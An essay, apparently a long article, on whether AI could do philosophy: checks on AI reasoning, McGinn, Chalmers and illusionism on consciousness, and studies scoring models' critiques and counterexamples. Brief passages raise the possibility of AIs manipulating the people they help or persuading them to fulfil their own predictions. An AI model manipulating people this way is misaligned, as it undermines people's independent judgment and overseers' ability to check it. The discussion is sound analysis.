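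The plan could go wrong because two sets of rules can do equally well on every verifiable question and still disagree about ethics. For example, suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one and using the organs. Nearly everyone feels this would be wrong. An AI following one set of rules might treat that feeling as strong evidence against any theory that permits the killing, while an AI following the other might treat it as a bias to overcome. This difference has no effect on how well either AI forecasts elections or proves theorems, so the test can't show which set of rules is better.

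Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs would start from better intuitions than people do, since they should be free of human biases such as the tendency to neglect the scale of a problem. That would help where people already agree that something is a bias, but they don't agree on whether the intuition about the surgeon case is one.

At Forethought, a reader suggested that people could also judge whether the AIs' rules seem plausible in their own right, rather than relying only on extrapolation from verifiable questions. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the plan needs a supplement, and proposed also testing the AIs on unverifiable questions where people are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this was better but still too narrow, because people would need some method for deciding which answers to label as right. Both suggestions seem sensible, but they make the plan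 depend more on human philosophical judgment, and its main attraction was that it needed so little.

How well the rules would carry over to philosophy depends largely on how different it is from other subjects. If Williamson is right that it is not very different, a set of rules that worked in every science should also work in philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* suggests that, on his view, theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. It also quotes Wei Dai's contrary view that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy. One commenter supports Dai's view by arguing that physicists and mathematicians agree on their definitions and then get on with the work, while philosophers have to keep asking whether they are using the right concepts.

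Part of this dispute is testable. Developers could choose the best rules using biology and economics alone, then check whether the same rules rank highest in mathematics and history. If the ranking changed from field to field, we would have little reason to expect it to hold in philosophy. A ranking that stayed the same across very different fields would be some evidence for Williamson, though philosophy could still be an exception.

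The plan looks most useful for disputes that are partly about facts. Asked on the podcast for a moral controversy that AI might resolve, Shulman gave historical examples to avoid offending anyone. People once defended the power of kings by claiming it came from God, and justified keeping women out of professions partly with false claims about what women wanted and what would happen to society. An AI good at assessing evidence could have exposed many of these claims. It's harder to see what facts could settle whether experience is something beyond the physical, since physicalists and dualists can accept all the same results about the brain.

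### Agreement as evidence

Both plans would produce many AIs, whose answers could be compared. Bentham's Bulldog proposes building AI philosophers by several methods at once and trusting AIs on the questions where different models agree. If very different methods led to similar answers, that would be some evidence that the answers were true.

How much evidence the AIs' agreement provides depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. For example, five judges might vote on a yes-or-no question.

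| Five judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 84% |
| Each right 70% of the time, all errors shared | 70% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 32% |

In the first row, the chance that at least three of the five judges are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, the chances of exactly three, four and five being right. If the judges share all their errors, five are no more accurate than one. The last row applies when a question has a tempting wrong answer that misleads most judges. Voting then makes things worse, because the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single judge.

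Unanimity among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five agree only about 17% of the time, and when they do they are right about 99% of the time. If they share all their errors, they always agree and are right 70% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking these two cases are equally likely should be only about 74% confident in a unanimous answer, because unanimity is itself a sign that the judges share their errors.

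Agreement between language models is weaker evidence for an answer when developers have trained them on much of the same text and with similar methods, as they usually do. Researchers have measured artificial consensus among models in controlled tests. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had different training data and different rules of reasoning. Even then, nearly all the text comes from humans, so a mistake that humans are prone to could appear in every model. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two AIs give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong.

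Shulman is more optimistic, at least about questions of fact. He imagines groups with opposed interests each training their own AI to make accurate predictions, then examining its internal workings to find out what it represents as true. He expects the AIs to agree. Scientists whose religions have incompatible creation stories still reach the same conclusions about when the dinosaurs lived, and that agreement can impress people who couldn't follow the research. This is a good reason to take agreement seriously where predictions can be proved wrong. But the scientists agree because their conclusions all had to fit the same rocks, and there may be no comparable evidence in a dispute about the hard problem of consciousness.

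In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a reader proposed a less demanding approach, in which researchers would build successively better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether they continue to agree with one another and with careful human reasoning as they improve. Their answers could differ as long as each judged the others' acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test because nobody knew it existed. He thought it much safer either to reach a real understanding of philosophy or to let a group of excellent researchers and philosophers decide what to delegate, somewhere protected and without time pressure. The second option avoids trusting a machine's answer early, but it offers little to people who need an answer soon.

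### Reasoning as humans would on reflection

Carlsmith sets a different target, which is for an AI to extend people's concepts to unfamiliar cases in the way they would. He thinks of philosophy partly as this kind of extension. Ordinary life gives people plenty of practice at judging what is honest, for example, but not at judging what would be honest for an AI that can predict how they will react to every sentence. Even if such a case has no objectively correct answer, people could care a great deal that an AI extended the concept in their way, and they might not be able to say exactly what that way was.

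Being able to reason in their way would not be enough, because a superintelligence could know perfectly well what people would conclude about some new form of influence and still act on a different standard. Carlsmith suggests several ways to develop both the ability and the disposition to use it:

- collecting examples of people applying a principle to a new case as it comes up, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers
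- having the best human philosophers evaluate reasoning that they could not have produced themselves, and then using AI to extend their judgment further
- giving AIs a chance to reflect on their own principles in a contained setting, and studying where they end up
- developing tools that show how an AI reached its conclusion

Much of this resembles the ladder and would have the same problems, but some of it can be checked. For example, an AI could predict what a group of people would conclude about a question after studying it for a month, and researchers could then ask them. Such tests would provide weaker evidence about what people would conclude after years of reflection. The group would also have to study the question without the AI's help, because otherwise the AI could make its prediction come true by persuading them.

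People may also reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions. Carlsmith treats this as the same problem as deciding whose values an AI should follow, and he doesn't try to settle it. He doesn't think an AI has to match human reasoning perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the cases that matter, and the same could be true of a person and an AI. The match has to be closer in borderline cases with very high stakes. He would therefore build safe AIs for less delicate work first and use them to help solve the harder problem. But he worries that work on preventing manipulation can't be put off, since those early AIs may already be able to manipulate the people they help.

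Training an AI to follow human wishes could also make it a worse philosopher. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain about ethics, and shouldn't assume that the values it would reach on reflection match any human's. If training discourages this line of thought because it makes the AI less obedient, it may suppress or distort the AI's philosophical reasoning. The size of this effect is unknown, but the possibility is a reason not to take an AI's agreement with human views as evidence that those views are correct.

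Carlsmith's target, the answer people would give after thinking for a long time, suits ethics better than the hard problem of consciousness. If there is a fact about why experience exists, it doesn't depend on what people would say. But Carlsmith suspects that once science has changed its picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether some concepts still apply. A philosopher who thought consciousness was one of these concepts could accept the answer people would reach on reflection as good enough, though most people who believe in the hard problem probably would not.

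### Recording the arguments

People have less need to trust an AI if they can inspect the whole argument for its answer. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. Pensatura keeps arguments in a form people can inspect. It splits a philosophical question into tasks for AI, such as investigating sources, developing arguments and examining objections, and then constructs an overall answer. It also stores the work so that it can be used or challenged in later inquiries.

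Each stored argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections, which is useful because a critic may accept every premise and still deny that they establish the conclusion. The system also keeps rival interpretations of a text and marks any improved version of an argument as different from what the author wrote. Clay and Ontiveros say they have a working prototype, which so far covers only philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give an AI that helped design the tests it had to pass.

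Pensatura uses Lean to check arguments that it has put in formal terms. In philosophy, a successful check often leaves a lot to dispute. Take a familiar argument about free will:

1. If determinism is true, nobody could have done otherwise.
2. If a person is responsible for an act, that person could have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Lean would accept this argument if the same symbol stood for "could have done otherwise" in both premises. But many philosophers think the phrase means something different in each premise. In the first, it means that a person could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. In the second, they think, it means only that the person would have acted differently if they had wanted to. If the formal version uses a separate symbol for each meaning, the conclusion no longer follows. Lean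 can check what follows from each version, but not which version is faithful to the argument.

It also can't establish whether the premises are true. The prototype includes some means of assessing probabilities, but these have to start from somebody's judgment. Suppose one person gives the first premise a probability of 90% and the second 80%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 72%. Another person accepts the 90% but gives the second premise only 20%, which makes the chance 18%. They can agree that the argument is valid and that both calculations are correct. The record would at least show them that they disagree about the second premise. It would be more valuable if it also contained the best objections to that premise, but the record can look complete and still omit an objection that nobody thought of.

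Clay is asking philosophers to help define success for a system like this, so there is not yet an agreed standard for the quality of its answers. Justin Weinberg, editor of the philosophy news site *Daily Nous*, introduced Clay's post with some doubts about treating philosophy as a matter of producing answers and about the drive to make it efficient. He still thinks the system would be an important technology if it came close to working.

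The record could grow too large for people to read. Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Most of this is presumably working material that nobody needs to read. But if even one token in a thousand entered the record, it would grow by roughly 1.5 million words a day at present usage. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through only 120,000. Readers would have to rely on other AIs to tell them which arguments were worth checking.

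## Whether greater intelligence could solve the hard problem of consciousness

Whether a more intelligent AI could solve the hard problem depends on why people have failed to. Human minds may lack a concept that the answer requires, and a different kind of mind might have it. The physical facts may not contain the answer, in which case even a perfect reasoner couldn't derive it from them. Or the question may rest on a mistake, and an AI would need to explain why so many people ask it. Philosophers defend all of these views.

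### Missing concepts

The best-known argument that people lack a necessary concept comes from McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He doesn't think consciousness is supernatural. He thinks an ordinary property of the brain explains it, but that humans are cognitively closed to that property, meaning that their ways of forming concepts can never reach it. In outline:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
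2. People could form a concept of this property only by examining their own experience, by observing the brain, or by inferring it from what they observe there.
3. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. The senses show things laid out in space, and no spatial property of the brain seems able to explain experience.
5. Inference from observations of the brain leads only to more physical properties, because nothing else is needed to explain those observations.
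6. So people cannot form the concept, or understand any theory that uses it.

McGinn supports the first step by comparing consciousness with life. Living things came from lifeless matter, so there must be some natural account of how, whether or not anyone can find it. For the fourth, he asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. For the fifth, he uses the example of the molecule, a concept people formed by imagining much smaller versions of the objects around them. Smaller parts of the brain, however, are no more helpful in explaining consciousness than the parts we can see.

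The fifth step looks weakest. McGinn considers evidence from introspection and evidence from the brain separately, but a neuroscientist who records volunteers' brains while asking what they experience has both. The neuroscientist's aim is to explain why the two go together, and the missing property would be relevant to that even if it were irrelevant to explaining the brain recordings alone. McGinn could reply that nobody knows how to get from such correlations to the right concept, which may be true but doesn't prove that nobody could.

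Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition, not really an argument, that it relies on a naive empiricism, and that it fits badly with intellectual history. The first objection seems fair about the fourth step, which depends on what readers can imagine. Many people once could not imagine how chemistry could produce a living thing.

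*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) points to another gap in McGinn's argument. People might be able to state, test and use a theory without ever finding it satisfying. Quantum mechanics is roughly like this for many physicists. McGinn's evidence is largely that every proposal leaves people baffled, but this could reflect how they feel about the proposals rather than a limit on the concepts they can form.

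A different objection is that nobody can understand a question without some idea of what would answer it. McGinn answers this well by imagining a creature that can think only about things it can perceive. It could notice that a sealed gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. So a creature can understand a question whose answer is closed to it. McGinn's argument doesn't show that humans are in this position, and he admits that the long failure to explain consciousness only suggests it.

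### Whether an AI could escape closure

Some kinds of mind can solve problems that others can't, such as arithmetic, which humans can do but armadillos can't. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it, and absolutely closed if none could. He doesn't decide which applies to the problem of consciousness, but says he wouldn't be surprised if no possible mind could solve it.

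He can just about imagine a mind that would solve the problem. People seem to form mathematical concepts without relying on perception or introspection. A mind that formed all its concepts this way, including those of the brain and of experience, might find the problem easy.

This gives some hope to people who want to hand the problem to AI, but not because AI might be more intelligent than we are. McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not be enough. Our descendants will still be stumped, however big their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts as we do. Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, suggests that we may be either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way". Making a human-like AI a thousand times faster would help only with the first.

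McGinn also suspects that the faculties that make people good at physics may prevent them from understanding consciousness. If so, an AI trained to excel at physical science could be even less able to understand it than a person. He thinks the correct theory of consciousness is probably quite simple, since consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution, long before language. A mind of modest ability that thinks in an unusual way might therefore find the theory, even though a brilliant conventional mind would miss it.

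Language models seem similar to humans in this respect. They learn to talk about pain from people who introspected and about neurons from people who looked through microscopes. Training on human text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so it does little to encourage concepts that no person has used. Later training on mathematics leaves more room for new concepts, because a computer can reward a correct proof even if its method is strange. But no comparable reward exists for a correct theory of consciousness. Developers could train a model directly on brain recordings, though McGinn would reply that these are still physical observations.

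Even an AI with a mind very different from ours might have its own cognitive closure, or limits on what it can understand. McGinn argues that people can't fully understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, because they would need a concept of that experience and can't acquire the concept without having the experience. He concludes that a solution for human experience wouldn't extend to bats or Martians. By the same reasoning, an AI with alien experiences might be able to explain its own experiences but not human ones.

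### A gap that physics cannot close

Chalmers thinks the obstacle would remain for any reasoner who used only physics. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, develops an argument usually known as the structure-and-dynamics argument:

1. Physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, which means how things are arranged and how they change and affect one another.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, only further truths about structure and dynamics follow.
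3. Truths about what an experience is like are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So no truth about what an experience is like follows from physical theory.

Someone who knows how water molecules attract and slide past one another can work out that water will flow and take the shape of its container. This fully explains why water is liquid, because being liquid is just behaving in this way. A complete account of the brain would likewise explain why a person with a burnt hand pulls it back, but Chalmers thinks it would not explain why the burn hurts.

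He supports the third premise with the idea of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience. He claims only that the idea contains no contradiction, not that zombies exist. If that is right, the physical description alone doesn't imply that anyone has experiences.

More intelligence wouldn't help, because the argument for the hard problem already allows for unlimited reasoning power. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined what was in effect a superintelligence, a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the atoms in ammonia but couldn't deduce what it smells like. Herbert Feigl later imagined another, a Martian superscientist who could not know what colours look like.

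Some physicalists deny that there is a gap and say that once all the functions are explained, nothing is left to explain. Others accept that nobody will ever deduce experience from physics but insist that experience is physical anyway. On that view, Chalmers's argument concerns only what people can work out, so no conclusion about what exists follows from it. A third group accepts that there is a deep gap now but expects it to close eventually. This view leaves the most room for an AI to deduce experience from physics, but its supporters have to say which premise of Chalmers's argument will turn out to be false. The argument would still apply to a new physics that also described only structure and dynamics.

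Philosophers also dispute what counts as "structure". Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but later proposed defining spatial terms by the experiences that things in space cause. Critics object that some truths about experience would then follow trivially from structural ones. *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* (2018) argues that the two views are compatible. Even if the critics are right, their point would not help an AI explain why a burnt hand hurts.

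Even if an argument of this kind is sound, AI could still be useful. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers proposed treating experience as basic, much as physicists treat electric charge, and looking for the principles that connect it to physical processes. One principle he suggested is that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, whatever they are made of. An AI could be very good at finding such principles, because it could search through enormous numbers of candidates and compare them with what people report while researchers record their brain activity.

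But different laws can fit all the reports. Suppose one law links experience to a certain organisation in any material, and another links it to the same organisation only in living tissue. They make identical predictions about every human being and opposite predictions about a computer with that organisation. Human reports could help us rule out many bad laws, but we couldn't use them to choose between these two.

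### A mistaken question

Illusionists think there is no hard problem to solve. On their view, people's introspection misrepresents what is happening in their brains and makes it seem as if they have special, non-physical experiences. Illusionists think we need to explain why it seems that way.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gives a neutral version of this task. The meta-problem is to explain, without mentioning consciousness, why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is human behaviour, and presumably some mechanism in the brain produces it. Finding that mechanism is ordinary science, however difficult. Chalmers isn't an illusionist, but he thinks everyone should want a solution to the meta-problem. According to Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, 39 colleagues replied to him in a special issue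 of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

He approaches the problem by imagining how to design a robot. A robot with a camera would benefit from keeping track of its own states, but tracking every calculation would be wasteful, so it might simply record that it is seeing red. If asked how it knows that there is a red object, it could answer that it sees one, but if asked how it knows that it sees one, it would have no further reason to give. It might then treat seeing red as something simple that it knows directly and that has no obvious connection to circuits.

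This explains a good deal, but Chalmers points out that it applies equally to beliefs. People know directly that they believe Paris is the capital of France, but they find this far less mysterious than pain. An adequate solution has to explain the difference. It also has to explain why people can accept that objects don't have colours in the way they appear to, yet find it almost impossible to accept that their pain is an illusion.

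An AI could propose mechanisms for all this and test them by building them. When he wrote, Chalmers knew of just one attempt, by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris. They used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated assumptions, to make a simple software agent whose reports resembled human ones in some respects. Current language models write much more fluently about the mystery of consciousness, but that shows little about why they do so, since they were trained on the writing of thousands of people who did the same. A better test would be whether a system produced the puzzle without being trained on text about it.

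A solution would also help people who believe consciousness is real choose between theories of it. Chalmers argues that whatever mechanism produces consciousness should play a central part in producing people's judgments about it. This poses a difficulty for integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system integrates information. Under the theory, a computer simulation of a brain could lack the required integration and still make exactly the same reports about consciousness as the brain, so it is unclear what integration contributes to those reports.

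Whether solving the meta-problem would get rid of the hard problem is less clear. Illusionists can argue as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that doesn't depend on consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are unjustified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are unjustified.

Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could still justify confidence in consciousness once science has explained away all the intuitions in its favour. Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this justifies their beliefs whatever caused them. He adds that something can play a causal role even if an explanation leaves it out. A programmer might describe human reasoning without mentioning the neurons that carry it out.

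An AI that solved the meta-problem would make illusionism more attractive, and Chalmers expects support for it to grow if researchers ever agree on a solution. But the solution would not settle whether direct acquaintance can justify a belief. That is a conceptual question, and Chalmers and Frankish could still disagree about it even if they knew the complete mechanism.

### Whether an AI without experience could understand the problem

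In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does learn a new fact, then some facts about colour vision are not physical.

An AI without experience would be worse off than Mary, who has seen grey and felt pain and so knows roughly what sort of thing she is missing. The AI would have read every description of red and pain without ever having experienced anything. McGinn remarks in a footnote that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the mind–body problem, even if it could appreciate other problems.

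How much this matters depends on the task. As Chalmers mentions, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby studied the physiology of colour vision although he had no cones in his retina and could not see colours. He could rely on what other people told him. An AI could likewise use human reports to look for the laws connecting brains and experiences, or to solve the meta-problem. If illusionists are right, Mary gains at most a new ability when she leaves the room, such as recognising red by sight, so the AI isn't missing any facts.

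A lack of conscious experience matters more when an AI has to judge whether an explanation of consciousness is complete. Such an AI might define experience as whatever causes humans to talk about experience, and then find that cause. It would have no independent way to tell whether its account had left out what people were talking about.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the human intuitions that models learn from text could partly make up for this. A model could probably learn to predict very accurately which theories people would reject as incomplete. That would help screen proposals, but the predictions would only reproduce human verdicts. In the PhilPapers survey, about twice as many respondents said there is a hard problem as said there isn't. An accurate model would predict roughly that split, but its prediction wouldn't show which side is right.

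The blogger also suggests building conscious AIs and asking them the question, but nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. SciTechDaily reports the views of Tom McClelland, a Cambridge philosopher who defended agnosticism about artificial consciousness in *Mind & Language* in December 2025. Some people think the right computational organisation would be enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living body. McClelland argues that both views are leaps of faith, because we have no deep explanation of consciousness to support either. Common sense tells him that his cat is conscious, but he doesn't trust common sense about machines, because it evolved before machines existed.

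He thinks that at best people are "an intellectual revolution away" from a workable test, though he calls himself only a "hard-ish" agnostic and allows that the problem may be solvable. If he is right, the plan is close to circular, because developers would need something like a theory of consciousness to know that they had built the AI that was supposed to provide the theory.

Asking the AI doesn't get around this, because a system can claim to be conscious for reasons other than being conscious. Chalmers notes that the agent built by Muehlhauser and Shlegeris reproduced some features of human reports of consciousness, although it was so simple that most people would deny it was conscious. Developers could build several kinds of AI and hope that at least one had experiences, but they wouldn't know which one to believe if the answers differed.

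### Whether people could recognise the answer

Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, imagine the year 2250, when some humans have upgraded themselves into superintelligent beings. These beings agree that they have solved the hard problem and say the solution is obvious, but it sounds like gibberish to the humans who refused to upgrade. Perhaps the unenhanced are cognitively closed to the solution, as McGinn thinks, or perhaps the upgrade went wrong. The unenhanced could upgrade to find out, but if the superintelligent beings' way of thinking is flawed, they would only acquire the same flaw.

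People can have good reason to accept a theory they don't understand if it gives results they can check. A five-year-old can't follow relativity, but can see that satellite navigation, which has to correct for relativistic effects, finds the right street. An AI's theory of consciousness might similarly predict that an unusual pattern of brain stimulation would produce a colour nobody had seen before, and volunteers could test this. A long run of surprising successes would be strong evidence that the AI had found real connections between brains and experience.

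If an AI correctly predicted which brain states accompany which experiences, that wouldn't show it had explained why they are connected, since dualists and physicalists could accept the same predictions. If the AI's theory supported one side by using a concept that humans lack, the predictions would give people little reason to trust that part of the theory.

McGinn offers a more modest way for people to benefit. He distinguishes explaining how the brain produces consciousness from getting rid of the sense that this must involve a miracle. He thinks people could lose that sense just by becoming convinced that an ordinary explanation exists, even if they can never understand it. An AI whose incomprehensible theory kept making correct predictions could help convince them. But this may not satisfy them, since it seems a bit like being told that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists without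 being allowed to see it.

### What each view would count as a solution

In general terms, Chalmers thinks a solution to the hard problem would use natural principles to explain how and why physical processes come with experience. Illusionists would reject even this description, because it assumes that the relevant kind of experience exists.

| View | What would count as a solution | What an AI could contribute |
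|---|---|---|
| McGinn: humans lack the concept | A theory identifying the natural property of the brain that explains consciousness | Perhaps the theory itself, if the AI formed concepts in a very different way, but people could not understand it |
| Chalmers: experience does not follow from physics | Basic laws connecting physical processes with experiences | Candidate laws, tested against human reports |
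| Physicalists who accept a permanent gap in explanation | Good evidence that each experience is identical with some physical process | Evidence for particular identities, but no deduction of experience from physics |
| Frankish and other illusionists | An explanation of why people believe they have experiences that science cannot explain | The mechanism behind those beliefs |

Suppose an AI worked out how the brain produces every statement people make about consciousness, and experiments confirmed it. Frankish, an illusionist, could regard the problem as solved. Chalmers would say that the AI had solved the meta-problem, which he counts as one of the easy problems, and would still want the laws that connect physical processes to experience. McGinn would say that the AI still hadn't found the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He proposes testing any solution by whether it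 relieves the pressure to deny that consciousness exists, but an illusionist has no reason to accept that test.

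## Controlled tests of AI at philosophy

Researchers test AI on smaller philosophical skills that experts can judge, such as telling whether an objection works or finding a counterexample to a definition, because nobody can mark an AI's theory of free will as right or wrong. An early study, from 2023, tested only imitation. According to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), GPT-3 produced texts comparable to those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, though they convinced mainly non-specialists. Newer tests are more demanding, but they still rely on human graders, who may disagree with one another.

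### Grading objections

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 short texts that each defend a position. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings in total, and the lead author, Emery Cooper, gave 946 of them.

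The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much of the position depends on the claims the critique attacks. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes.

The rubric gives the example of someone who thinks that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would reduce this to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength is about 0.17.

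Raters score correctness separately, because a critique can be true but beside the point, or can refute a position while making mistakes elsewhere. They also score clarity, irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, raters multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for things like insight and errors. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. For example, saying that most philosophers reject dualism does not count as an objection to it.

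### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One item in the dataset concerns the is–ought gap, the idea that no set of purely factual statements implies that anybody ought to do anything. The position claims to bridge the gap:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises seem to state facts about Aunt Dahlia. One critique, which three experts gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it.

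Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the same critique 0.9. Its response correctly described the premise as grammatically descriptive, but then treated the content of the belief as a hidden moral claim. It also praised the critique as insightful.

A better critique is that the second premise contains an "ought". The argument works only if people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim, although it looks like one about her reliability. The experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

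This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. "You've hidden an 'ought' in your premises" is often the right reply to arguments like this one, so a model that recognises the pattern could easily stop there. When the researchers put example ratings in the prompt, models could reason much more thoroughly and avoided some but not all of these failures.

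### How the models ranked

Cooper and colleagues compare models using pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that puts a pair in the same order as the human expert has an error of 0. If it reverses the order, its error is the difference between the expert's two scores. If it gives both critiques the same score, its error is half that difference. The researchers average the errors within each position, then across positions.

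Cooper scored the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that reversed these scores would lose a full point. If she had scored them 0.43 and 0.45, it would lose only 0.02. The smaller penalty makes sense because such a small difference in an expert's scores may well be noise.

| Judge | Average error, against Cooper's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
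| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Random scores should get half of the total difference wrong. By that measure, GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong. The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

Newer and larger models generally did better. The ranking shows no clear sign that training models to please users and to be safe makes them worse at judging arguments or questioning widely accepted ideas, as Cooper and colleagues had thought it might. Their manuscript dates from September 2025, and companies have since released stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. If the trend has continued, these would probably score better.

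In 2025, people still matched Cooper's ratings more closely than AI did. The researchers also used a second measure, roughly the average difference between two judges across all the scales. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The two other raters they checked this way were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

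For a more careful check, the raters scored up to 52 critiques separately, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. GPT-5's ratings differed from the average of the raters' final ratings by 0.169, while the raters' own initial ratings differed from it by 0.081 to 0.127. This comparison slightly favours the humans because each contributed to the final average. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models are beginning to approach expert performance.

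The data have other weaknesses. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could get a good score partly by recognising the style. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately added critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly praised, which makes the dataset harder for those models in particular. Emery Cooper gave nearly two-thirds of the ratings, so a model's score also depends a lot on how closely it agrees with Cooper.

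### Whether extra reasoning helps

Reasoning in steps has helped models greatly with mathematics and programming, but it helped less consistently when Cooper and colleagues tested models on philosophy. They compared ten pairs of models that were the same or nearly the same, except that only one of each pair reasoned before answering. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and it never changed the error by more than 0.015. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

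Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, making AI better at mathematics may not also make it good at philosophy.

The reasoning models GPT-5, o3-pro and o3 took three of the top four places. None of them was in the ten pairs that compared models with reasoning on and off, so we don't know how well they would have done without reasoning. Training a model to reason might improve its judgment in ways these comparisons don't reveal.

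The prompt may also matter. Cooper and colleagues used a simple prompt without examples for the ranking. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller models do well on the four abilities it tests under better prompting conditions. A model that gains little from reasoning after a bare instruction might gain more if the prompt included examples of careful philosophical reasoning.

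Tests on scientific arguments give some support to the pessimistic reading. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), o3 struggled with stance detection (working out whether a text supports or opposes a claim). Models also had trouble identifying evidence and tended to choose the most common label. These results show that a strong reasoning model can be weak at handling arguments, but they don't rule out that reasoning helped it.

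### The counterexample game

Philosophers refine definitions as well as judge arguments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models could improve a definition by repeatedly criticising and repairing it. Philosophers have used this method since Plato. In the *Republic*, someone defines justice as paying back debts, and Socrates objects that you shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad.

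Drucker, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. For each definition, a model gave a counterexample, another model (or another copy of the same one) revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions prohibited switching to a different concept or merely listing exceptions.

In the longest version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, for a total of 6,000 cycles across all the concepts. Claude Opus 4.5 also played against itself for ten rounds at a time, adding 1,200 cycles. Newer models have since replaced all four.

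The early rounds could go well. One definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Every human rater accepted it, since poker is still a game even when a player is miserable.

Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5 rated the definitions for accuracy and conciseness. The accuracy ratings rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while the conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The longer definitions tended to turn into lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

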